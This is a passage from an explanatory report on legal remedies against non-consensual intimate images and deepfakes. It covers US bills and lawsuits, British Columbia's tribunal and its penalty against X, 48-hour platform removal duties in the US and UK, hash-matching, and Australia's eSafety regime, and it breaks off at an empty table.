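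A separate bill, the *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (NO FAKES Act), would protect people's voices and likenesses from highly realistic computer-generated replicas, sexual or not, with exceptions for uses such as news reporting, parody and criticism. S&P Global reported that statutory damages would range from $5,000 to $25,000 per violation and that record companies, actors, OpenAI and YouTube supported the bill. NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed it because the group expects platforms to remove lawful content.

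Under the bill's removal procedure for platforms, a poster could object to a removal, and the platform would restore the material unless the complainant sued within 14 days, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Anyone who knowingly filed a false objection would owe at least $25,000, but the victim of an anonymous poster would have to find the poster to collect it. The Judiciary Committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 24 June 2026. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it single-handedly on 30 September.

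| | 2022 civil action | DEFIANCE Act | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Passed the Senate, no House vote | Out of committee, blocked on the Senate floor |
| Conduct | Disclosing an intimate image | Also making, sharing or soliciting an intimate deepfake | Unauthorised realistic replicas of a voice or likeness |
| Sum without proof of loss | $150,000 | $150,000 or $250,000 | $5,000 to $25,000 per violation |

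### One suit from start to finish

Suppose an account with a blank profile posts a real nude photo of a woman in Oregon, and she sues under the 2022 law. She doesn't know who runs the account, so her lawyer files the case against "John Doe" and asks the judge for permission to demand records before the case formally gets under way.

Her lawyer then sends the platform a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, asking for the account's email address, phone number and login records. The platform will usually warn the user, who can anonymously ask the judge to block it. The US Constitution protects anonymous speech, so many courts require evidence of a valid claim before they let a claimant identify a critic or a whistleblower. A woman who can show the judge the photo and swear she never agreed to its publication should meet that standard fairly easily.

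The login records may contain only internet addresses. The victim then needs a second subpoena, to the internet provider, to learn which customer was using an address at a given minute. Providers delete these records after a time, so a victim who waits a year may find nothing left. If the offender used a service that disguises his address, she may be unable to trace him. Even a successful subpoena identifies only the person who pays the bill, who may be the offender's mother or flatmate.

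If the claimant traces the offender to another country, she has to formally deliver the court papers to him. Many countries accept them through an international convention on serving documents, under which a government office in the offender's country passes them on. This often requires a translation and takes several months. If she has no street address for him, she can ask the judge to allow delivery by email.

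If he ignores the papers, the court can enter a default judgment, treating the facts in her complaint as admitted, although the judge must still decide whether an American court has authority over him. The fixed sum is especially useful at this stage because the judge can award $150,000 without a hearing on what she lost.

She then has to collect the award. If he lives abroad, a court there will apply its own rules on whether to enforce an American judgment, and may see a large award without proof of loss as a punishment it has no duty to carry out. If he lives in the United States, she can seize money in his bank account or have his employer deduct part of his wages.

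A judgment can last for many years, so the judgment-proof man's future wages matter as well as the $4,000 he owned in the earlier example. Federal law generally lets a creditor take up to a quarter of take-home pay, so a man who takes home $600 a week could lose $150 a week, or $7,800 a year. At that rate he would need about 19 years to pay off $150,000, ignoring interest. Some states protect wages entirely. Bankruptcy may not free him from the debt, because American law does not cancel debts for wilful and malicious injury.

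### The record industry's campaign

American copyright law lets copyright owners recover statutory damages without proving loss. The range is $750 to $30,000 for each work copied, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. From September 2003 to 2008, the big record labels used the threat of such awards against some 30,000 people accused of sharing music online.

File-sharing programs exposed each user's internet address to anyone on the network, so the record labels' investigators could collect addresses in bulk. Most victims of image-based abuse lack this advantage. At first the labels demanded names from internet providers without suing anyone. In late 2003 an appeals court ruled that the law did not allow this for providers that merely carried the traffic, so the labels began suing users as John Does and subpoenaing providers for the users' names.

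Nearly everyone the record companies identified settled, typically for $3,000 to $5,000. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a mother in Minnesota, refused. In 2007 a jury ordered her to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs. Two later juries set the figure at $1.92 million and $1.5 million, before an appeals court restored the original sum in 2012. She said she couldn't pay any of these amounts. At the first trial, a record company's lawyer testified that the lawsuit campaign as a whole was losing money.

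Surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project suggest that the suits quickly reduced downloading. The share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003, or about 35 million people, to 14% at the end of that year, though some may have kept downloading but stopped admitting it. By early 2004 the figure had risen to 18%, partly because of paid music services. Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided relying on self-reports by tracking what more than 2,000 users actually shared. Most of the heavy sharers cut back after the legal threats, and lighter sharers did so to a lesser extent, but plenty of music remained available.

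Even with 30,000 cases, each of those 35 million people had less than a one in 1,000 chance of receiving a demand over five years. At a typical settlement of $4,000, the expected cost was less than $4 per person. People cut back far more than that sum would justify, probably because news of the suits led them to overestimate the risk. Some seem to have revised their estimate later, as with the drunk-driving crackdown.

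At the end of 2008, after five years of suing individuals, the record labels stopped filing new mass suits. Instead, they wanted internet providers to warn customers and penalise repeat offenders. Unlike this well-funded industry, victims of image-based abuse have no trade association willing to lose money on thousands of cases, so it is hard to imagine them mounting a campaign on even this scale.

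### Mass suits and the price of settling

Producers of pornographic films have shown that suing individuals can be profitable. They record the internet addresses of people sharing a film, sue a John Doe, get the customer's name from the internet provider and offer to settle. Matthew Sag and Jake Haskell found that suits against unnamed file-sharers made up roughly half of all American copyright cases over three years in the mid-2010s. Such suits are still common, and one company, Strike 3 Holdings, filed more than 3,000 in 2024.

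Sag and Haskell argue that these claimants price settlements just below the cost of a defence, whether or not the person did anything. Let *D* be what it costs to fight the case, *q* the chance of losing and *A* the award. Someone who cares only about money will pay any demand up to

*D* + *qA*.

An innocent defendant who faces $10,000 in legal costs and a 5% chance of losing $150,000 in statutory damages should be willing to pay up to $17,500 to settle. If the claimant had to prove a loss, and could prove only $2,000, he should pay at most $10,100. Statutory damages therefore raise the settlement value of this weak claim by $7,400. Embarrassment raises it further, since few people want a public court file linking them to pornography.

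Lawyers at an American firm called Prenda Law used this kind of lawsuit to commit fraud. They uploaded pornographic films to file-sharing sites themselves, then sued people who downloaded them and demanded about $3,000 each. They took in about $6 million before they were prosecuted, and one was sentenced to 14 years in prison. Judges have disagreed about lawful suits of this kind. In 2018 a judge in Washington, D.C., refused Strike 3 a subpoena and accused it of treating the court like a cash machine, but an appeals court overturned the refusal.

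Laws on image-based abuse carry some of the same risk. The 2022 law lets a winning claimant recover her legal fees but gives no matching right to a winning defendant. The DEFIANCE Act would let a judge protect the claimant's identity but has no such provision for the accused, whose reputation might suffer badly from the filing alone. It would also cover people who ask for and receive a deepfake, which could create a large pool of defendants. In principle, a celebrity's lawyer could sue everyone who requested a deepfake of the celebrity on a message board and send each of them a letter citing possible damages of $150,000.

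The risk is smaller than in copyright, mainly because the claim belongs to the person in the picture, and most victims will have only one case, while a film company can sue over every film it owns. Congress could reduce the risk further by setting a range instead of a flat sum, as copyright law and the NO FAKES bill do, so that a boy who forwarded one picture doesn't owe as much as a man who posted hundreds. It could also let judges award legal fees to defendants who face baseless claims.

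### A cheaper route in British Columbia

In Canada, British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act, in force since January 2024, moved these cases from the ordinary courts to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that also handles small claims and disputes in blocks of flats. The aim was to spare victims the slower, more expensive court process, according to CTV News' *B.C. man awarded $5,000 in damages*.

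The Act covers threats to share an image as well as sharing it. The image may show someone nude, nearly nude or engaged in sexual activity, and the face need not be visible. The Act also covers images "altered in any way". According to the Vancouver lawyer Lee (2026), in *Sharing Someone’s Intimate Images in B.C. Now Costs Up to $75,000*, the province takes this to include deepfakes.

A victim can apply online for a protection order and for damages from the person who shared the image. A protection order requires that person to take the image down and destroy all copies. The tribunal can also direct platforms to remove and delete the image and search engines to stop listing it. If someone disobeys a protection order, the victim can return and ask for a penalty, which goes to the province. In Australia, a regulator brings such penalty cases instead.

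Both sides usually argue in writing before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which can accept evidence that a court would exclude. In *AQ v. BT* (2025), neither side had a lawyer and the respondent lived in another province. The tribunal opened the file in 2025 and decided the case on 28 March of that year, so it took less than three months. In *AZ v. AG* (2025), the respondent ignored the notice and the tribunal went ahead without them. That case took less than nine months.

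The number of cases the tribunal has decided is harder to establish. The tribunal generally does not publish protection orders or penalty decisions, because the details could identify the victim. A count of published decisions would therefore leave out most of the orders that get images removed.

Until March 2026 the tribunal could award no more than 5,000 Canadian dollars, and its first award, to a man whose nearly nude photo appeared publicly after a flirtatious exchange of messages, was for that amount. On 18 March the limit rose to $75,000. The tribunal has already used the new range:

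- In July a man who repeatedly posted videos of a near stranger had to pay $20,000, as Steacy (2026), in *Man ordered to pay $20K in damages for sharing woman’s intimate images*, reported.
- In August Lee described a $50,000 award against a man who had sent a former partner's photos privately to members of an internet forum. At least twelve of the photos reached the wider internet, and one post drew more than 30,000 views.
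- In December the tribunal awarded the full $75,000, according to The Canadian Press' *Man ordered to pay $75,000 after threatening B.C. woman with intimate images* (2026).

These figures vary with the conduct, unlike a flat $150,000. The tribunal's low cost also makes it more worthwhile to pursue an offender with few assets. A victim who fills in the forms herself may recover more than she spends even if he pays slowly, though she must still collect the money herself.

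### The penalty against X

The tribunal's best-known case tested whether a small provincial body could control a global platform. In March 2025 it ordered internet companies to remove and delete an intimate image of a woman it calls TR. In April, X blocked the image for users in Canada but left it visible elsewhere. One account kept posting it, and X blocked each new copy in Canada when TR reported it.

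TR asked for a penalty, and in *Re X Corp* (2025), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Eric Regehr found that X had done less than the order required. He imposed the full $100,000. The maximum for a company was $5,000 a day, capped at $100,000, and X had been in breach for about three months. Regehr reasoned that much of the harm lies in knowing that strangers can see the image, and most of the world still could. Canadians could also get around X's location-based block with software that hides their location. X had deleted posts that broke its own rules, so he saw no technical reason it could not delete this one.

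TR argued the case without a lawyer and won. Regehr refused her request to be paid for her time, partly because her submissions, which she had used AI to help write, contained a made-up quotation attributed to a real judgment. Tribunals where people appear without lawyers can expect more errors of this kind.

X had argued that a province cannot regulate what people see outside it. Regehr had no power to decide constitutional questions, so he assumed the law was valid. CANTECH Law's *X challenges global 'blocking order'* (2025) reported that X then asked a court to review the matter. British Columbia's attorney general publicly condemned the challenge.

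On 2 November 2026 the tribunal reversed the $100,000 penalty against X (Global News, *B.C. ruling reverses $100K penalty issued to X*, 2026). It ruled that it could not penalise X for failing to delete the image, and that blocking the image in Canada was a reasonable response (The Canadian Press, *B.C. tribunal rules X can’t be fined*, 2026). TR's order got the image blocked throughout Canada within weeks, which is more than many victims manage. But anyone abroad, including a relative or a future employer, can still see an image that X has blocked only in Canada.

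### What a judgment is worth without the money

The obvious objection to all these laws is that victims will never collect most awards. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded a woman $1.2 billion against a former boyfriend who had spread intimate images of her. Her lawyer said she was unlikely to recover the money, but that the verdict had restored her reputation.

Some victims do benefit from a court's finding that they did not consent. They can show it to an employer, a university or a relative who assumed they had posted the pictures themselves. But the finding alone does not penalize the defendant, and a default judgment carries less moral weight than a finding after a contested trial. Some victims will also prefer not to create any court record of the images, even under a pseudonym.

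A deletion order has more practical value than damages, particularly against someone the victim knows. A former partner who has the only copies can end the risk by destroying them. The 2022 law lets a judge order a defendant to stop displaying an image, and the DEFIANCE Act would also let a judge order its destruction. A defendant who disobeys can go to prison for contempt, so the order has force even if he owns nothing.

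Such an order is nearly useless against an anonymous stranger who cannot be found. British Columbia's law works better in that situation because the victim can get an order against the platform without first learning who posted the image. TR never had to identify the person behind the account that kept uploading her image.

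## Legal duties on platforms to remove images

In British Columbia, a victim who wants to force a platform to remove an image must first apply to a tribunal. The United States and Britain have passed laws that require platforms to delete an image within 48 hours of a valid request, without the victim having to go to a tribunal or court.

### The American duty, step by step

The removal duty in Section 3 of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after the Act's criminal offence. It covers websites, apps and other online services that serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for users' posts, as social networks and video-sharing sites do, or regularly publish or host intimate images without consent as part of their business. The second test covers a revenge-porn site even if its owner posts everything. The Act excludes internet access providers, email, and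 services such as online newspapers, where the provider chooses most of the content and readers' comments are incidental. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the duty, also counts messaging and gaming services as covered, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026).

A victim starts the process by sending the platform a written request. It must contain:

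1. her physical or electronic signature;
2. enough information for the platform to find the image;
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any details that help the platform judge this;
4. a way to contact her.

A parent, lawyer or anyone else she authorises can file the request for her. The Act does not require an identity document or a home address, and under the FTC's guidance, people without an account on the platform have the same rights as account holders.

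The FTC (2026) treats deepfakes as covered by Section 3. The section refers only to an "intimate visual depiction", the same term that leaves it unclear whether the 2022 right to sue covers deepfakes, but the Act defines a digital forgery as one kind of intimate visual depiction. A fake is covered only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture, so a crude collage or a drawing falls outside the duty.

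The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and at most 48 hours after it receives the request. Because the limit runs from the request, a fake that a woman discovers and reports five days after someone posts it can lawfully stay up for a full week. Hanna Basha, a British lawyer who represents victims, asked why the similar British limit was not 24 or even 12 hours, IBTimes UK reported.

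Within the same 48 hours the platform must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". Because the duty is limited to these copies, a platform can argue that it did not know of a copy in another user's album, or that a cropped version is not identical. The FTC's guidance is more demanding than the statute. It tells platforms they must find duplicates, and suggests that they use hashes to stop the image from reappearing and share those hashes with other organisations. Such guidance does not bind courts.

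The Act also shields platforms from claims by people whose posts they delete, if the platform acted in good faith and on facts that made unlawful publication apparent. This protection applies even if the image later proves to be lawful. It does not cover platforms that keep a disputed image up in good faith.

If a platform fails to comply, the FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Under the agency's general statute, each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation, so a platform that ignored one valid request for ten days past the deadline could in theory owe $530,880. The Act extends the FTC's authority to non-profit organisations, which it normally does not cover. Congress gave enforcement to the FTC alone, so a victim whose request goes unanswered can complain to the agency but cannot sue the platform under Section 3.

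### Britain and the European Union

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a duty on image removal to the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's main internet law. The duty applies to search engines and to services on which users share content. According to a UK government policy paper, a service must use "proportionate systems and processes" designed to remove a reported image, and any content that is the same or substantially the same, within 48 hours of the report.

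The British duty concerns the platform's systems, so a well-run platform that misses one image has not necessarily broken the law, whereas the American duty applies to each request. The British wording, "substantially the same", should also cover cropped or recoloured copies, which the American "identical" arguably leaves out.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can impose much larger penalties than the FTC. The UK government's *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours* puts the maximum fine at 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, and the service can also be blocked in Britain. A company commits a crime if it disobeys a formal Ofcom order to remove intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). But some provisions of the Act do not yet have a starting date, and Ofcom planned to consult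 by the end of 2026 on how services should meet the 48-hour duty, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires every hosting service to accept notices of illegal content and decide on them in a "timely" and "diligent" way, but it sets no deadline. A host that knows about illegal material and does not act promptly can become liable for it. National law determines what is illegal. The strictest duties, including a duty to assess and reduce risks such as gender-based violence, apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU.

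| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after a report | 48 hours | 48 hours | None fixed |
| Copies | Known identical copies | Same or substantially the same | No general duty to search for them |
| Maximum fine | $53,088 per violation | 10% of worldwide revenue | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Poster's right to contest removal | None in the Act | Complaint to the platform | Complaint to the platform, then an outside body (small platforms exempt) |

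### How one report can reach many platforms

All three laws make the victim report to each platform separately, unless platforms share information about what they have removed. They can do this by sharing hashes. StopNCII, a free service for adults run by the British charity SWGfL, creates the hash on the victim's own phone or computer and sends only the hash to a database. Participating companies, which include Meta and TikTok, compare new uploads with the database and review or block anything that matches. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service for images taken before the person was 18, called *Take It Down*, which is separate from the Act of almost the same name.

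These services need a perceptual hash, which stays almost the same when a picture looks almost the same. An ordinary file hash would be nearly useless for this, because changing a single pixel changes the whole code. In a simplified version of a perceptual hash, software shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and writes a string of 64 digits, with 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for each darker one. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their strings differ. If the limit is eight, a copy that differs in three positions counts as a match. Unrelated pictures differ in about 32 positions on average, since each digit agrees half the time by chance.

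Cropping defeats the method because it moves everything in the picture. Trimming a strip from the left edge shifts faces and bodies into neighbouring squares, which changes perhaps 20 of the 64 digits. Mirroring does much the same. A platform could catch more of these copies by raising the limit from 8 differing digits to 20, but it would also match more innocent pictures. A large platform checks so many uploads that even a tiny error rate produces a great many false matches.

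| What someone uploads | Ordinary file hash | Perceptual hash |
|---|---|---|
| The same file | Match | Match |
| The same picture, saved again at lower quality | No match | Usually a match |
| A cropped or mirrored copy | No match | Often no match |
| A new fake made from the same photo | No match | No match |

The hardest problem with intimate deepfakes is that offenders can keep making new ones. When platforms block a real photo, the offender may have no other, but a nudify service can turn the same holiday picture into another fake whose hash is not in any database.

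Britain is nonetheless basing most of its policy on hashes. On 18 May 2026, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) announced that its codes of practice would recommend hash matching to certain services. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a minister told Parliament in June that services would have to use perceptual hashes or show that another method works equally well. SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* reported that Ofcom expected platforms to have measures in place by 30 September.

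The government also wants victims to have to report an image only once. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, ministers must designate a registry, such as the Revenge Porn Helpline, which SWGfL also runs, to give internet companies information about known images. After an evaluation, ministers can introduce further measures, which Osborne Clarke lists as fees for platforms, a duty to remove anything on the register and keep users from encountering it, and penalties of up to £3 million. StopNCII already does much of this for companies that choose to join. A mandatory register would add the rest, provided that Ofcom can reach them.

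### The audit of X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much difference a legal duty makes. At the time, no federal law required platforms to remove intimate images, but copyright law required them to remove infringing material after a valid notice. X had separate forms for reporting intimate images and copyright infringement, and the researchers submitted the same pictures through both.

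The researchers used AI to generate nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and ran face-recognition and reverse-image searches to make sure the pictures resembled nobody real. Ten new X accounts each posted all five pictures, for a total of 50 posts, with the same three hashtags that are popular for pornography on X. The researchers reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as non-consensual nudity and the 25 from the other five as copyright infringement. The messages were as similar as the two forms allowed, but one began by stating that the sender was the person in the photo, and the other that the sender owned the copyright. The team watched each post for 21 days.

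| | Copyright notice | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | – |
| Action against the accounts | Temporary suspension of all five | None |

X promised in its policy to immediately and permanently suspend the original poster of such an image, but it did nothing to the five accounts reported under that policy.

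The sample of 50 posts is less informative than its size suggests. X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of the same woman within minutes of each other, so its moderators probably made about five decisions rather than 25. The pictures also averaged only eight views each, and all showed young white women. X might respond differently to a picture that thousands of people are sharing, or to a well-known victim. But chance is unlikely to explain why X removed all the copyright-reported pictures and none of the others, and the researchers changed little except the legal basis of the report.

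Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law, though. The copyright in a photo normally belongs to whoever took it, who may be the abuser, and a victim probably has no copyright in a deepfake. X also forwards the complaint, including the sender's name and street address, to the person who posted the picture. A victim can request removal under Section 3 without owning the copyright or giving a street address.

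The researchers wanted the law changed, and Congress has changed it. X's app now lets users report content under the Act. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that Qiwei, the audit's lead author, thinks the Act could fix the failure the audit measured, because X responds to legal pressure and not to its own stated policies. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the audit since May 2026. A repeat would need a new design, because the Act protects only identifiable individuals and X could legally ignore a report about an invented woman. Researchers would need volunteers willing to appear in the fakes.

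### Outside the large platforms

Copyright notices work much less well on the wider web. For *A Law of One's Own*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked daily whether 70,502 web addresses still worked. The addresses came from 1,564 copyright complaints about intimate images in Lumen, a Harvard-hosted archive of removal requests. Only 4% of the pages were gone within 48 hours of the complaint, and more than half were still up after 60 days.

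This sample probably contains too many sites that refuse to remove images, because most of the complaints in the archive went to search engines, and people often complain to a search engine only after the site itself has refused. Nearly all of the complaints came from performers whose paid material someone had copied, and just 50 concerned private images. Still, the gap between 4% in two days on the web and 100% in about one day on X is very large. X has staff who handle legal notices, an American address and a lot to lose. In a longer series of more than 54,000 complaints, Qiwei and colleagues found that small sites, not large platforms, hosted most of the private images reported.

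Shultz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their European Parliament search, mentioned earlier for its results from a seized site. Between 26 and 30 September 2026, they used Google's search tools to look for the names of all 720 members on 200 sites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or covertly taken pictures of women in public life. They did not open or download any images. They found 50 members, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. They sorted the results into five categories, and a member could appear in more than one.

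| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual image live on the site | 8 |
| Page about the member that links to a nudify service | 22 |
| Live page under the member's name, raw material for fakes, or a request for them | 11 |
| Search result remains, but the content cannot be found | 37 |
| Search result remains for a site that authorities have taken down | 26 |

The figure of 50 covers everyone "depicted in or associated with" such material. The searchers found a live manipulated image for eight of them, all women. Some of the 37 may never have had a fake made of them, since site owners use politicians' names to attract searches. But the method could find only what Google had indexed, so it missed private groups and closed forums.

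The 22 pages that link to a nudify service matter most for removal duties. A typical page shows the politician's official portrait and biography next to the link and invites readers to make an intimate image, but contains none itself. A notice-and-removal rule has nothing to remove until a reader makes an image, and that image is then on his own device.

Shultz and colleagues blame the failure on a mismatch between the law and the sites. The EU's duty to assess and reduce the risk of gender-based violence applies only to the largest services. The 200 sites are small and only have to respond to notices. Many are registered or hosted outside the EU, and their owners are often anonymous. EU privacy law also forbids the fakes, but enforcement depends largely on victims noticing them and complaining, and authorities can seldom make a foreign operator appoint the required EU representative.

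The sample of 200 sites cannot prove that most of the harm is on small sites, because the researchers chose those sites and left out social networks. The copyright data support the researchers' view, but the Grok episode, which took place on a single large platform, is evidence against it. The most likely explanation is that large platforms spread images widely for a short time, while small sites keep them for years. A 48-hour rule with heavy fines deals mainly with the large platforms. Operators of small sites abroad can ignore an American or British deadline much as they ignore copyright notices, unless a company they depend on, such as a host or a search engine, cuts them off.

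### Enforcement since May 2026

Most large platforms had a reporting route by the deadline. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 apps and platforms, repeated three times between 12 and 19 May. The checkers found some way to report an intimate deepfake on every platform but Apple's App Store. Several were hard to find or awkward to use:

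- Bluesky appeared to require an account, although the FTC says people without one have the same rights.
- Snapchat had an online route, but the checkers found no option for deepfakes inside the app.
- Tumblr's app mentioned the Act but not fakes, so a victim might not realise that it covered her.

A separate review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid services can push the official forms down the search results.

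A platform can offer a removal form without removing anything. The FTC (2026) reminded 15 large companies of their obligations in May, and the following week, on 19 May, it opened a website for complaints about platforms. The next day the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 nudify services that appeared to offer no way to request removal. The law fits these services poorly, because they usually deliver each picture to one customer, and the woman in it does not know it exists. In September the FTC's consumer alert *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to complain if a platform had not acted within 48 hours.

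As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have brought a case under Section 3 or published the number of complaints it has received. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of a case does not mean the agency has lost interest, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether platforms are complying. A count of complaints would help only a little, because it would omit victims who never found the form. The share of requests that each platform met within 48 hours would be more useful, but Section 3 does not require platforms to publish it.

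### False requests and lawful pictures

The first objection to the American law is that dishonest people could abuse it. Anyone can request a picture's removal by claiming to be the person in it or to act for that person. Section 3 sets no penalty for a false request, whereas a copyright notice must state under penalty of perjury that the sender is authorised to act for the owner. The poster has no right to be told about the request or to answer it. The criminal part of the Act exempts images that are a matter of public concern, but the removal part does not. So a photo that proves a politician's misconduct might be legal to publish but still subject to removal on request.

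The X audit offers indirect evidence that false requests would succeed. The researchers sent copyright notices in the names of women who did not exist, with randomly generated street addresses. Under American law, nobody can normally own the copyright in a picture made entirely by AI. X removed all 25 posts anyway and suspended the accounts.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and immunity for wrongful removal will lead platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries most about consensual material posted by sex workers, trans people, and political speech that the government dislikes. When President Trump promoted the bill to Congress in 2025, he said, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too".

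Suppose, hypothetically, that checking a request properly costs a platform $8, one request in ten is false, and each wrongful deletion costs the platform $5 in lost goodwill. Deleting everything unchecked would cost an average of 50 cents a request. If the FTC penalised one in 1,000 ignored valid requests at the full $53,088, ignoring requests would cost about $48 each, so the platform would delete without checking. If the FTC penalised only one in a million, ignoring a request would cost about five cents, so the platform would do nothing. More enforcement would therefore move the platform from ignoring requests to deleting images without checking. Checking would be the cheapest option only if a wrongful deletion cost the platform more than $80.

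The fines and the deadline push platforms to remove too much, and would still do so if Congress repealed the shield against lawsuits over removals. American platforms could already delete almost any post without fear of a lawsuit, because of the 1996 law and their own terms of service, so the shield matters less here than its critics suggest.

Defenders of the Act reply that it covers only intimate images, so its mistakes will affect far fewer posts than those of a general rule on harmful speech. That limit helps less than it seems to, because a platform that never checks requests will also delete pictures that aren't intimate. Defenders also point out that wrongly leaving an image up can do more harm than wrongly removing one. A performer whose video disappears for a week loses income, but a woman whose abuser's video stays up for a week may lose far more.

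Posters should have a right to object to removals, but copyright law's procedure would hurt victims. Like the one in the NO FAKES bill, it lets an anonymous abuser get the material restored unless the victim goes to court. The EU's approach is better. Platforms must give the poster reasons for a removal, and all but small platforms must hear appeals and suspend people who repeatedly send baseless notices. The picture can stay down during the appeal. Congress could adopt these rules, with a penalty for knowingly false requests, without lengthening the 48-hour removal deadline.

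With hash-sharing, one false entry in a database could block a lawful picture on many platforms at once. Nobody can tell from a hash whether the picture is intimate, or whether the person who submitted it is the one shown. Each platform can guard against this by having someone look at the first match before blocking the rest. A mandatory British register would need to require such a review and provide a way to get an entry removed.

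### Private messages

The FTC treats messaging services as covered by the removal duty, but a victim has to tell the platform where the image is. She usually cannot do so if a group she does not belong to is sharing it, and disappearing messages may leave nothing for her to identify. If messages are end-to-end encrypted, so that only the sender and recipient can read them, the company cannot search for copies either. It can still act if a member of the group reports the image.

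Phones could check pictures sent in encrypted chats by comparing each one with a list of hashes of known images before encrypting it. Privacy advocates object that the same software could search for anything a government added to the list. American law does not require such checks, since platforms must make only reasonable efforts to find known copies. That limit seems right for now, even though much of the abuse, particularly among schoolchildren, happens in private chats. The police or a school can do more about those images than a removal form can, because they can talk to the people in the group.

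### Uneven enforcement

Because the FTC alone enforces Section 3, its choice of targets determines which platforms have reason to comply. Pfefferkorn expects platforms close to the administration, particularly X, to face few consequences whatever they do, and politically weaker companies to work hard to appear compliant. The agency has not yet brought a case, so there is no evidence for or against this prediction. Its first warnings went to nudify services, which have few political allies.

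The concern is reasonable, because Pfefferkorn expects the one platform that researchers had found ignoring every nudity report to escape enforcement. Congress could reduce the risk by letting state attorneys general enforce the duty alongside the FTC, as it has in several consumer laws. It could also let victims sue a platform that misses the deadline, though that would put more pressure on platforms to delete images without reviewing them. Or it could create a specialised public body that takes complaints and orders removal itself, as Australia's does.

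### What removal leaves in place

Removal reduces harm because fewer people see the image, and an employer or relative is less likely to come across it later. For a real photo that few people hold, deleting it quickly and sharing its hash may be enough. But victims still have to do the work, as Qiwei told Hindi. They have to search for the images, document them, report them, check that they were removed, and start again when they reappear on another site.

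A platform can comply fully with Section 3 by deleting the image, leaving the person who posted it free to upload another. Section 3 does not require platforms to cut off repeat offenders or to keep posters' login records, which the police or a claimant may need. Under copyright law, by contrast, platforms are expected to cut off repeat infringers, and in the X audit the copyright notices led to suspended accounts.

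*From Celebrities to Anyone* collected 24,105 pieces of AI-made sexual material from one 4chan board in 41 days, or almost 590 a day. Most of the people shown were not celebrities. Users posted requests, and others answered about 23% of them. A small group of active makers, mostly using open-weight models, supplied a large share of the material. The American removal duty appears to cover the board because it consists of user posts. But even if the site deleted every reported picture on time, each victim would first have to discover that a stranger or an acquaintance had asked for one. The makers would also keep their models and could replace a deleted picture in minutes.

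## Regulators that take complaints: the Australian model

Under the American and British removal rules, a victim writes to each platform herself, but in Australia she can ask an independent regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), to do it for her. eSafety takes complaints, free of charge, about intimate images that someone has posted or threatened to post without consent. It can order the removal of an image and take the person who posted it to court.

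### One complaint from start to finish

A woman in Perth who finds a fake sex video of herself on a website can report it to eSafety or authorise someone else to do so. She doesn't have to know who posted it, as long as she states that she cannot identify them.

eSafety's staff then check the complaint against the Online Safety Act 2021. The Federal Court judge Longbottom (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)*, set out the rules in the first case to seek a civil penalty under the Act. Nobody may post an intimate image of another person, or threaten to, if either of them ordinarily lives in Australia. The image need only appear to depict the victim, so the rule covers deepfakes. She does not have to prove harm or a motive, and in court the poster has to produce some evidence if he claims she consented. The Act exempts some uses, such as genuine medical or scientific ones. A woman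 who once agreed to a post and has changed her mind can send eSafety an "objection notice" instead.

If the video is online, staff usually write to the platform first, and the platform decides what to do. eSafety used to call these messages "informal requests" and now calls them "complaint notifications". According to eSafety's *FOI 25278 Document created under section 17 of the FOI Act*, the new name makes clear that they tell a platform about possibly harmful material without directing it to act.

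The next step is a formal removal notice, a legal order that normally allows 24 hours. The Commissioner can send one to:

1. the service on which the image appears;
2. the person who posted it;
3. the company that hosts the service.

The 2018 version of the previous online safety law already contained all three kinds (Australian Government, 2018). An individual who ignores a notice faces a penalty of up to 500 "penalty units", whose value Australia raises from time to time. In late 2023 the maximum was A$156,500 for an individual and five times as much for a company. Each day of delay counts as a separate breach.

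The Commissioner can also give the poster a remedial direction, which might require him to delete his own copies and never post the victim's image again. If he ignores that too, eSafety can issue an infringement notice, a fixed fine that he can pay to avoid court. Only a court can impose the full penalty. It decides on the balance of probabilities, and the money goes to the state. eSafety leaves criminal charges to the police.

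### Where the power lies

In answer to a freedom-of-information request, eSafety released figures on how often it takes each step. Australian financial years run from July to June.

| Period | Complaints | Valid and over the legal threshold | Informal notifications | Formal removal notices | Remedial directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
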